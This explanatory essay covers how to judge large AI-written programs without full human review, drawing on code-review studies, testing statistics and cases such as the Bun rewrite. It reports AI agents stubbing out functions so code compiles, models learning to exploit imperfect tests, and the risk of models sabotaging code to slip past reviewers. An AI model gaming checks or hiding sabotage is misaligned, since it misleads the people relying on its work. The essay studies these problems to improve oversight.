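# Verifying AI-generated code without line-by-line review

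## The problem: a program too long to read

Verifying AI-generated code without line-by-line review means using evidence other than a full reading to decide whether a program is fit to use. The need comes from agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps, running commands and editing files themselves. An agent can turn a request in ordinary language into a finished program with a set of passing tests. Someone then has to decide whether to use the program.

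Suppose the program is 100,000 lines long and the person deciding whether to accept it reads 400 lines an hour (a round assumption; measured rates vary). Reading every line once takes 250 hours, a little over six working weeks. That doesn't include time to go back to line 3,000 after finding that line 80,000 depends on it. By the second week, the agent may well have rewritten the part that the reader has finished.

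### A small example

A function that computes an invoice total can illustrate the basic terms. The *specification* states what the function must do: multiply each item's price by its quantity, add up the results, subtract the customer's discount, add 20 percent tax, and round to the nearest cent. A *test* runs the function on one chosen order and compares the result with the expected one. For example, three notebooks at €4 and a pen at €2 come to €14, a €2 discount reduces that to €12, and tax brings the total to €14.40. The *oracle* is whatever determines that €14.40 is correct. Here it is a stored number, but a rule, an older invoicing program or an accountant could also serve. A *test suite* is a collection of such tests.

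Whether the test catches a mistake depends on where the stored number came from. Suppose the agent misreads the specification and takes the discount off after tax, so its function returns €14.80. If an accountant worked out the expected total by hand, the test fails and reveals the mistake. If the same agent wrote the test from the same misreading, the expected total is also €14.80 and the test passes. This is a *shared error*, and rerunning the test will not expose it.

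The specification also doesn't cover a discount larger than the order. The total could stop at zero, or the shop could owe the customer money. An agent that doesn't ask which is intended will choose for itself.

When the function is ready, the agent submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to a shared code base. In a *code review*, someone reads the changes and either approves them or asks for corrections. Reviewing ten lines takes minutes, and a reviewer who knows the specification has a fair chance of noticing that the discount is in the wrong place, even if the test passes. The same reviewer would have little chance of noticing that mistake in 100,000 lines.

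### Four questions about an unread program

"Does it work?" bundles together several questions that need different evidence.

The obvious question is whether the program does what its users asked for. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude agents rebuild ten Linux command-line utilities from their manuals. One was make, a program that builds other software by following recipes in a file. The agents' version passed all the agent-written tests and went through more than 20 rounds of audit by separate agents, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found the gaps by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, and repairs took about another week.

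A program that does what was asked may also do something else. An invoice function could return €14.40 and also copy the customer's address into a public log file. A test that compares totals would pass either way, and nobody writes down everything a function must not do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and one reason they gave for stepping in was that an agent had changed more than they requested. Even reading all the code would not fully settle whether anything else happened, because an agent may delete data or open a file of passwords while it works and leave no trace in the finished code. Of the survey respondents who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely.

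Security is a separate matter because it concerns inputs designed to cause harm. An auditing agent found that one of the rebuilt utilities, a file-transfer program, printed a remote server's replies straight to the user's terminal, so a malicious server could insert control commands. A program can have that flaw and still transfer every file correctly. Overall, though, Shafique and colleagues found the rebuilt utilities typically as reliable as the human-written versions, and often more so, under fuzzing, which means running a program on very many machine-generated inputs to find failures. The rebuilt utilities had fewer memory errors but more hangs. Fuzzing of this kind detects crashes and hangs, but not incorrect results such as a wrong invoice total.

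The last question is whether anyone can maintain the program. When a tax rule changes, somebody has to find the places where the code applies the old one. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which agents helped people with an initial task but left them understanding the code less well. Most of the advantage vanished when participants had to extend the program without the agent. Shafique and colleagues propose treating the prompts and rules that produced the program as its specification, so that people edit those and agents update the code. They tried this successfully on one utility. It may well make maintenance easy, but nobody has read the updated program either, so the other three questions have to be answered again.

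### Where the worry came from

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, raised this problem before agents could write programs of this size. In 2023 OpenAI had a research programme on what it called superalignment, the control of AI systems much smarter than people. In outlining the problem, OpenAI described a future system that proposes a million lines of very complicated code in a programming language it invented. The programme's paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) used nearly the same example and stated that people could not reliably judge whether such code follows the user's intentions, whether the model answers questions about it honestly, or whether the code is safe to run.

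The concern was about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces whatever they rate highly. If the raters can't tell good code from bad, training can reinforce bad code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) studied this difficulty by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a strong model on the weak model's labels and measured how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reaches with correct labels. With labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 closed about half of the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80 percent when the researchers added a training term that reinforced GPT-4's confident answers. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, strong models usually closed only about 10 percent of the gap.

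That last figure is the discouraging one, because judging outputs is the task closest to the million-line example. Even a full recovery would only produce a better-trained model, and we still wouldn't know whether a particular program is fit to use.

Later alignment papers used the same example with larger programs; *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has a billion lines. AI has since written a program of about a million lines, though in a somewhat different form from the one OpenAI imagined. In May 2026, agents rewrote Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the job took 11 days, with one engineer directing about 64 copies of Claude at the peak, and ended in a single pull request that added 1,009,272 lines. (Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and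 owns Bun.) At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, nearly 200 times the reading speed assumed above. At that reading speed, the whole pull request would take about 2,500 hours to read, more than a year of full-time work. Sumner read a lot of it and relied on tests and AI reviewers for the rest.

The code OpenAI imagined was too difficult for people to understand. Bun's code is ordinary, and according to Sumner anyone who understood the old version can follow the new one, but there is too much of it to read.

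Bun is not an isolated case. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) describes the Craft suite, a set of open-source replacements for programs such as Photoshop and Word, which agents and human contributors brought to 2.6 million lines in 12 days. By then the suite had 30,928 test functions, but its own roadmaps still listed all twelve applications as alpha or earlier. On a smaller scale, Slashdot's *Amazon's HR Lead Uses AI Tool to Write 100,000 Lines of Code* (2026) relays an executive's account of producing that much code 25 years after she last programmed.

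Small changes also add up to a lot of reading. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a study in which one developer went from a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000. Reading all of that at 400 lines an hour would take a colleague 25 to 50 hours a week.

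*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of AI-written code gives no real assurance, cannot keep pace, and should be replaced with review by agents. The argument about pace is persuasive, but it is less clear whether agent review eases the burden on people. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no link between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. This finding is based on correlations among survey answers, and it doesn't show how many faults the AI reviewers caught.

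### Mistakes, shortcuts and sabotage

How much a given check is worth also depends on how the fault got into the program.

Most faults are presumably honest mistakes. After Bun's entire test suite had passed, users and developers still found 19 regressions, things that had worked before the rewrite and no longer did. One came from an assertion, a line that stops a program when some condition is false. The line looks almost identical in the old code and in Rust, but the old code always ran whatever was inside an assertion, whereas the compiler drops the Rust form that the agents used from the released version. This assertion also registered a file so that a web page would reload when the file changed, so reloading broke in the released version but still worked in the developers' debug version.

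An agent can also take a shortcut, satisfying the check without doing the task. Companies train coding models partly by rewarding output that passes tests, even if that output is an invoice function that returns €14.40 whenever it receives the order with the notebooks and the pen. During the Bun rewrite, Sumner asked for code that compiled, and agents replaced some of the troublesome functions with stubs, which compile but do nothing useful. A new instruction to the AI reviewers stopped this within hours. The episode looks like a learned shortcut, but it doesn't prove that training was the cause. It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a failure is a shortcut or an oversight. Shafique and colleagues found that the rebuilt version of less, a text viewer, accepted eleven options and then ignored them, though it passed 1,217 of 1,221 tests.

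Sabotage is code that a person or model wrote to do harm and escape notice. An example is an invoice function that is correct for every customer except one, whose total always comes to zero. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on OpenAI's automated reviewer, Trębacz acknowledges that coding models may cause severe incidents "either accidentally or on purpose", and that a model might write code designed to get past the reviewer. This risk is greater at OpenAI because the same model writes and reviews the code. She presents it as a risk to prepare for and reports no case of it. The harmful intent could also come from a third party, since Wu and colleagues note that instructions hidden in material an agent reads can steer what it does.

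Testing the program on a few thousand random orders, with totals worked out independently, would expose the discount taken off after tax, because that mistake makes the total wrong on every discounted order. It would also expose the memorised answer if the agent had never seen those orders. It would very probably miss the code that favours one customer, because a saboteur chooses the trigger so that ordinary testing won't hit it.

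### What there is to go on besides reading

Tests are stronger evidence when someone other than the program's author wrote them. Bun's test suite predated the rewrite and made over a million checks on each of three operating systems. The agents also had the old program to imitate, whereas most new software has no earlier version. Dix (2026) responds to this objection in *The end of programming*, arguing that agents can do as well on new software if people build a good enough system for verifying it. His two examples, both additions to his company's database product, worked in trials but had not shipped. People can also test a program from outside by giving it real work with known results, as they could with a 100,000-line C compiler that Claude agents wrote.

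A person can still read selected parts of the program, such as the code that handles money and passwords. An automated reviewer can read the whole program and report suspected faults, but Trębacz warns that developers come to treat its approval as proof that code is safe.

A machine-checked proof can also show that a program meets a formal specification on every input the specification covers. A small checking program verifies each step of the proof. For the invoice function, such a proof would rule out the favoured customer without anyone reading the code, as long as the specification gives the right total for every customer and someone has read the specification.

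Ordinary use also reveals defects. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a company that adopted an agent-built code base of about 241,000 lines in a single step in July 2026. Many of the code's defects surfaced only under production load and real data.

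## Studies of people reviewing code

The assumed reading speed of 400 lines an hour is near the top of the range recommended in the best-known study of code review. The study took place at Cisco, where 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product before it entered the shared code base. In the ten months to May 2006, they carried out about 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Their reviewing tool, supplied by SmartBear, logged the size of each review, the hours spent and the defects reported. The study is old, and SmartBear analysed the data from its own tool.

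### Size and speed

SmartBear measured defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines. According to its summary in CM Crossroads, density fell dramatically once a review covered more than 200 lines. SmartBear called 200 lines a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. It also advised reviewers to go no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. It concluded that a reviewer who covers more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. The average review in the study covered about 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, though a few enormous reviews may have raised that average a lot.

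Nobody planted known faults in the code, so these figures don't give the share of faults that reviewers caught. Large changes may also contain fewer faults per line to begin with, for instance because they include copied or renamed files. SmartBear could not fully rely on the defects that reviewers had logged, so it counted defects by rereading the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. The direction of the result is believable, but the 200-line figure is a rule of thumb.

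Because review sessions have to be short, a long program takes much longer to read than the six weeks estimated earlier, which assumed full days of reading. Reading 100,000 lines takes 250 one-hour sessions. At two good sessions a day, that is 125 working days, or about six months. The blog Entropic Thoughts cites a slower pace from the book *Making Software* (2010). In the first hour of the day, a reviewer finds roughly one defect every ten minutes, as long as she reads fewer than about 50 lines in that time. SmartBear reported around 15 defects an hour, more than twice as many. Different definitions of a defect could explain the gap.

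Most of the defects that reviewers report would never show up in a test. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. Three quarters did not affect what the software visibly did, but fixing them made the code easier to understand and change. For every wrong total, a reviewer of the invoice function might therefore flag a confusing name, a duplicated line and a missing explanation.

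In about 15 percent of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the change for the reviewers before they began, and reviewers found barely any defects in those changes. Authors may have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or reviewers may have checked that the code matched the notes without thinking further. SmartBear read a sample of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the code. Agents can write such notes too, but if an agent has misread the specification, its notes may well repeat the misreading, and we can't infer from the Cisco data how reviewers would respond to that.

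### Why AI-written code may be harder to review

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (May 2026), the software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis argues that AI-generated code is harder to review. He reasons that a programmer working without AI usually can't make a non-trivial change to code she doesn't understand, so making the change tests her understanding. When an agent makes the change and the automated tests pass, that check is gone, and the reviewer can approve the change while mistakenly believing she understands it.

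Spinellis argues that people are also poor judges of their own understanding. He cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at a task overrate how well they do it, and concludes that junior programmers are most at risk. He also cites the illusion of explanatory depth. In the original experiments, people thought they could explain how devices such as sewing machines and can openers work in far more detail than they could. Spinellis thinks the same could apply to algorithms and software designs.

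His remaining points concern the code and the reviewer's attitude to it. A person's mistakes have many causes, such as a lapse of attention or a misapplied rule, and a reviewer who thinks differently has a chance of spotting them. A language model generates probable text, so its faulty code tends to look right. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much and check them too little, makes this worse by leading people to accept wrong suggestions and overlook what the system left out, such as a test.

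The argument about the lost test of understanding is persuasive, though it also applies to reviewing a colleague's code. The colleague presumably understood the code when writing it, but there may be no person who ever understood an agent's code. Balepur's experiment, in which people who worked with agents understood the code less well, fits this part of the argument.

The evidence on automation bias is more mixed. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the original code before ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot came out. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and rotated the labels among participants, so any difference in how they read the same passage came from what they believed about the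 code.

Participants spent longer looking at labelled code, whereas simple deference would have led them to spend less time on it. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60 percent, on one 25-line passage but made little difference on very short ones. Many participants said they read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the label did not change how far their eyes jumped across the code, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness (shorter jumps mean closer reading). This fits Spinellis's point about self-assessment reasonably well, although it concerns how carefully people read and not how much they understood.

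Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not score who found them, so the experiment does not show whether the extra time helped. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers who believed a machine had written a patch looked less at the code and more at the tests. Similarly, one of Khojah's participants described glancing at the code to rule out anything "absolutely stupid" and otherwise relying on the test cases. If the agent also wrote the tests, reviewers who rely on them can miss an error that the code and tests share.

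The labels included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it. Seven of them treated the prompt as requirements and checked the code against it. This could catch an invoice function that takes the discount off after tax, as long as the prompt specifies that the discount comes first. It would not help with the case where the discount is larger than the order, because the prompt doesn't cover it.

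Reviewers may also defer to an AI-written review of the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which expert developers received such reviews. The reviews redirected their attention and helped them find more minor issues, but the developers found no additional serious issues, saved no time and felt no more confident. However, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Sabouri and colleagues that developers readily accept AI suggestions at first but eventually keep only 52 percent of them. This suggests that developers don't defer blindly, but often notice problems only after accepting the code.

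So developers don't seem to accept code uncritically just because an AI wrote it. Spinellis's claim that faults in AI-written code are harder to spot remains plausible, but none of these experiments tested it directly. A direct test would have reviewers look for known faults, some made by agents and some by people, in otherwise similar code, and count how many of each kind they found.

### What reviewers do at work

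Surveys give very different impressions of how much AI-written code people read. Roy (2026), in *The Kitchen Loop*, cites two studies from 2025. Huang and colleagues found that 69 percent of professional developers carefully reviewed every change an agent made, and 75 percent read every line. Fawzy and colleagues found that 36 percent of practitioners who generated code with AI skipped quality checks entirely, while 10 percent handed the checking back to the AI that had written the code. (Roy built a system that relies on tests in place of line-by-line reading, so he has an interest in the second finding.)

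The two studies probably describe different people. Fawzy and colleagues drew on 101 practitioner sources about "vibe coding", in which people build software by prompting and pay little attention to the code, so their percentages may not apply to developers in general. Huang and colleagues studied professionals, who made an exception for unfamiliar tasks, where they let the agent lead and watched what the program did instead of reading line by line. Both sets of figures predate the strongest current agents, and reading every line was more feasible when agents wrote less code.

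Company records are firmer evidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

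By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

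The problem was the number of changes rather than their size, since a 61-line change is well within SmartBear's limit. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment. On these figures, the number of pull requests with no comment from a human reviewer roughly quadrupled.

This looks more like overload than deference to AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones were about as likely as the others to receive a human review. They drew about 9 percent more human comments after the June 2025 announcement, and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging. The comparison wasn't controlled, and the AI-authored changes may have differed in ways the records don't capture.

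Someone may have read a pull request without commenting on it. Roy cites a finding that 90.6 percent of agent-authored pull requests receive no human review, but such figures depend on what counts as a review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which compares pull requests by agents and people on GitHub, treats every pull request without comments as unreviewed, but acknowledges that some may have been approved without comment. At the company that He and colleagues studied, that rule would put the unreviewed share at 79 percent, while the records show 32 percent. The developer who prompted the agent may also have read the code before submitting it, which neither method would detect.

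Lighter review did not bring an obvious jump in failures. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems. Mäntylä and Lassenius found that three quarters of the problems reviewers catch affect only how easy the code is to change. If that holds here, the effects of missing those problems would take more than a few months to show.

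### What maintainers find after the tests pass

Maintainers, the people responsible for a shared code base, often reject changes that pass the tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on this by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In METR's March 2026 study, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade fixes for real problems in open-source software. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

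The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their judgments. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the problem. This is some evidence that plausible-looking AI code doesn't generally get past experienced readers. But the changes were small (the human-written fixes averaged about 17 lines), and the study can't show how many faults the maintainers missed.

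METR made a large allowance for inconsistency in the maintainers' reviews. It also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68 percent, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a change is bad. The agents had only one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would. The newest agents date from 2025.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, is meant to grade code by maintainers' standards. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task, setting the problem and writing the criteria for an acceptable solution. Tests, scripts and an AI grader then apply those criteria, so no maintainer reads the individual submissions. A solution scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion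 that a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. The other criteria affect how high a passing solution scores.

One task was to write a single function to handle all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function but used it only for the first line of a multi-line warning, and sent the other lines straight to the error output. The user still sees the same text, so a test that checks the output passes. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had decided that code with this problem should not be merged.

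Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, a prompt may point out a bug in one place when related code has the same bug, and a careful developer would fix both. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 percent. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1 percent in November, the best result in Anthropic's own comparison.

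The 49.1 percent score may understate the share of changes that a maintainer would merge, because minor flaws in an acceptable solution also lower it. Since no solution can score above 100 percent, at least 49.1 percent of the attempts must have cleared every blocker.

Maintainers' approval also has limits. While preparing the tasks, Cognition frequently found subtle cases that the projects' original solutions handled badly. In 80 percent of the tasks, its reference solution now differs from the one the project proposed or merged. An auditing agent found a security vulnerability in one original solution, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers after a person confirmed it.

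### Reading a random sample

A reviewer who can't read a whole program can still read part of it. Suppose the 100,000 lines are spread evenly over 1,000 files, and she picks 20 files at random. That is 2 percent of the program, or five hours of reading at 400 lines an hour. If exactly one file is bad, she has a 2 percent chance of picking it. Otherwise she will miss it, however carefully she reads.

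Her chance of picking at least one bad file rises quickly when the same kind of fault occurs in many files. With 50 bad files, the first file she picks is clean with probability 950/1,000, the second with probability 949/999, and so on. Multiplying all 20 probabilities gives a 35 percent chance that all the files she picks are clean, and so a 65 percent chance that at least one is bad. The last column of the table assumes that she recognises the fault in only half of the bad files she reads.

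| Bad files among 1,000 | Chance that the sample contains one | Chance that the reviewer notices one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 65% | 40% |
| 100 | 88% | 64% |

A clean sample is weak evidence even if the reviewer recognizes every bad file she reads. If about 140 of the 1,000 files were bad, she would still have a 5 percent chance of picking 20 clean ones at random. If only one file were bad, she would have to read 950 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

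Sampling therefore suits faults that come from an agent's habits, such as ignoring the error whenever the program fails to save a file. It is close to useless against the invoice code that favours one customer, because that code needs only one file. Choosing the files after the agent has finished at least prevents it from deliberately hiding the code in a file nobody will read. Some faults also span several files. If one file subtracts the customer's discount and another subtracts it again, each may look correct on its own.

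The reviewer could spend the same five hours on the files that calculate invoices. If there are 20 of them, she can read them all, and her chance of catching a fault in them depends only on whether she recognises it. She would still miss a fault the agent put in other files.

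## Theory: what a passing test suite can establish

Testing is also a kind of sampling, but of a program's inputs instead of its files. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, showed how small the sample has to be, using a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. The circuit accepts about 18 quadrillion pairs, and trying them all at tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Testers can therefore try only a negligible fraction, and they may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

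The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing can rule out bugs in a function with few enough possible inputs to try them all. Hardly any 100,000-line program has so few, and a program that large is unlikely to be entirely correct anyway. Dijkstra reasoned that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like pᴺ. For 1,000 components that are each 99.9 percent likely to be correct, that is 37 percent.

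Dijkstra's answer was to reason about the program's internal structure, which a person can't do if the program is too long to read. But she may only need to know that the program rarely fails, even if it has bugs, and tests can provide evidence of that.

### The rule of three

Let p be the share of customers' orders for which the invoice function returns a wrong total. If n orders are chosen independently at random, they all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1 percent and n = 3,000, that probability is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If p is higher, the probability is lower. So if all 3,000 orders pass, a statistician would say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent.

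The upper limit on the failure rate p after n passing tests is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: if n random tests all pass, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. With 200 passes, the limit is 1.5 percent.

The rule applies only if each kind of input appears in the tests as often as it does in real use. If a tester generates only orders whose discounts never exceed the price, three million passes don't show how the function handles orders whose discounts do. Even a representative sample can miss a rare case. If one order in 10,000 has an oversized discount, 3,000 random orders will include none 74 percent of the time. The rule also limits only how often the function fails, and one wrong invoice may cost far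 more than another.

The tests must also be independent, and tests in a real suite are often similar. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) uses an approximation from survey statistics, in which n tests with an average correlation of r count as about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand tests count as about ten. Test functions written for particular features are also not a random sample of what users do. For both reasons, passing all 30,928 of the Craft suite's test functions would not show that the software's failure rate is below 0.01 percent, the bound that 3/n would give.

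Finally, the oracle has to be right about every order, because even a clean run can't reveal a shared error.

### Failure rates too low to test

The number of tests needed grows quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined this problem for software such as aircraft controls, where the failure probability may have to be as low as one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. A program that fails once in a billion hours would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before its first failure. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies in parallel would still take about 342 years.

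Repairing faults during testing doesn't help enough, because the remaining faults get harder to find. In one data set that Butler and Finelli examined, a program failed on 0.26 percent of inputs after three repairs and still failed on 0.08 percent after six. They extended the trend to the reliability that aircraft need and estimated that the last necessary repair alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

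Most software doesn't have to be that reliable. An invoice function that runs in a millisecond can process three million test orders in under an hour, which is enough to support the claim that its failure rate is below one in a million, if there are three million correct totals to check the results against. For critical systems, though, Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is relatively modest.

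### How much a pass should change your mind

Unlike the rule of three, Bayes' rule accounts for how likely the program was to be correct before the tests ran. Suppose that out of 1,000 programs, 700 are correct and 300 have one fault each. All the correct programs pass, and the tests catch 90 percent of the faulty ones, so 30 faulty programs also pass. Of the 730 programs that pass, 700 are correct, so passing raises the probability that a program is correct from 70 to 96 percent.

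Now suppose that half of the faults are misreadings of the specification and that the tests contain the same misreadings. The tests can't catch the 150 programs with those faults. They catch 90 percent of the other 150, or 45 percent of all the faulty programs, so 165 faulty programs pass.

| What the tests catch | Correct programs that pass | Faulty programs that pass | Chance that a passing program is correct |
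|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of faulty programs | 700 | 30 | 96% |
| 90% of faults they don't share, none they share | 700 | 165 | 81% |
| Every fault they don't share, none they share | 700 | 150 | 82% |

The last row shows that more tests from the same source would add little. Even if they caught every fault they could, confidence would rise by only one percentage point.

The chance that a passing program is correct also depends on what share of programs were correct before testing. If a task is so hard that only 10 percent of programs are correct, and the tests catch 90 percent of the faulty ones, a passing program has a 53 percent chance of being correct. Nobody knows these figures exactly for a new program, so the calculation is more useful for comparing kinds of evidence than for producing a reliable number.

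Tests can be wrong in other ways too. *BACE* (2026), which describes a method for generating code and tests together, treats each test result as a noisy sensor reading. Faulty code can pass a valid test that doesn't trigger the fault, or a broken test that expects the wrong output. Correct code can also pass a broken test, but that pass provides no evidence that the code is correct.

### Trying again until the tests pass

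When a test fails, an agent usually changes the code and runs the tests again, which gives a wrong program another chance to pass. Suppose an agent cannot solve a task, so every attempt is wrong, and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

If an agent sometimes solves a task, retrying produces more passing programs but doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct. Suppose the agent solves a hard task on 1 percent of attempts, and every correct program passes the tests, along with 10 percent of wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, 10 correct programs and 99 wrong ones pass, so a passing program is correct only about 9 percent of the time, however many attempts the agent makes. If the agent solves the task on 70 percent of attempts, the same tests raise that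 figure to 96 percent. The person who receives the program may not know how hard the task was for the agent, but can ask the agent's operator how many attempts failed, since a long run of failures suggests a hard task.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real models. They had models write many solutions to small programming problems, accepted those that passed the problems' original tests, and checked them against much larger test suites. Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the researchers penalized each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. For weak models it could be zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all. These were older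 models, but the limit comes from the tests' errors and applies to any model that makes mistakes the tests can miss.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) measures a checker's errors before deciding how far to rely on it. It also accounts for correlation between repeated checks, since running the same unreliable checker twice is not equivalent to running two separate ones.

The retry calculation assumes independent attempts. An agent that reads the failure messages can fix real faults faster than independent attempts would, but it also learns what the tests check. This undermines the rule of three, which requires the program to be finished before anyone draws the test orders. If an agent keeps adjusting the invoice function until 3,000 known orders pass, a clean run is certain and is no evidence that the function handles other orders correctly.

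Training against a fixed test suite does the same thing on a larger scale, because it reinforces whatever passes. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained with imperfect checks may learn to exploit the checks' weaknesses, and experimenters have since observed this. Even when an agent honestly fixes a fault that a test exposed, rerunning that test shows only that the function now handles that order. The tester needs new orders to estimate the repaired function's failure rate.

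Choosing among programs is much less of a problem if they are all finished before the tester draws the orders. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 such programs and the tester keeps any that pass. The chance that at least one program with a failure rate of 0.1 percent or more passes all n orders is at most 1,000 × 0.999ⁿ. About 9,900 orders bring that below 5 percent, compared with 3,000 for a single program. This bound no longer holds if the agent sees which orders failed and rewrites its programs to suit them.

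### Two programs with the same mistake

Working out the correct output for every test input can be harder than running the program, which software testers call the *oracle problem*. An accountant who spends two minutes on each order would need 100 hours to work out 3,000 totals. It takes less work to have someone else write a second program from the same specification, then investigate any order on which the two programs disagree.

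By the 1980s, engineers had proposed this for safety-critical software. They had also proposed N-version programming, which runs several separately written versions at once and chooses the output by vote. The Airbus A310 already used two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and switched the system off if their outputs differed too much. Both ideas depend on separately written programs rarely failing on the same input.

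*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption on a large scale. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

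Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on 0.97 percent of inputs, which is within the 1.5 percent that the rule of three allows after 200 passes. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 joint failures, about a tenth as many.

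About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one version. For example, to check whether three points lie on a straight line, several programmers measured the angle at one of them but forgot that the points are in line when the angle is zero as well as when it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson had revised the specification carefully and did not think it was to blame. The faults didn't come from a shared teacher either, because in their preliminary analysis every common fault turned up at both universities.

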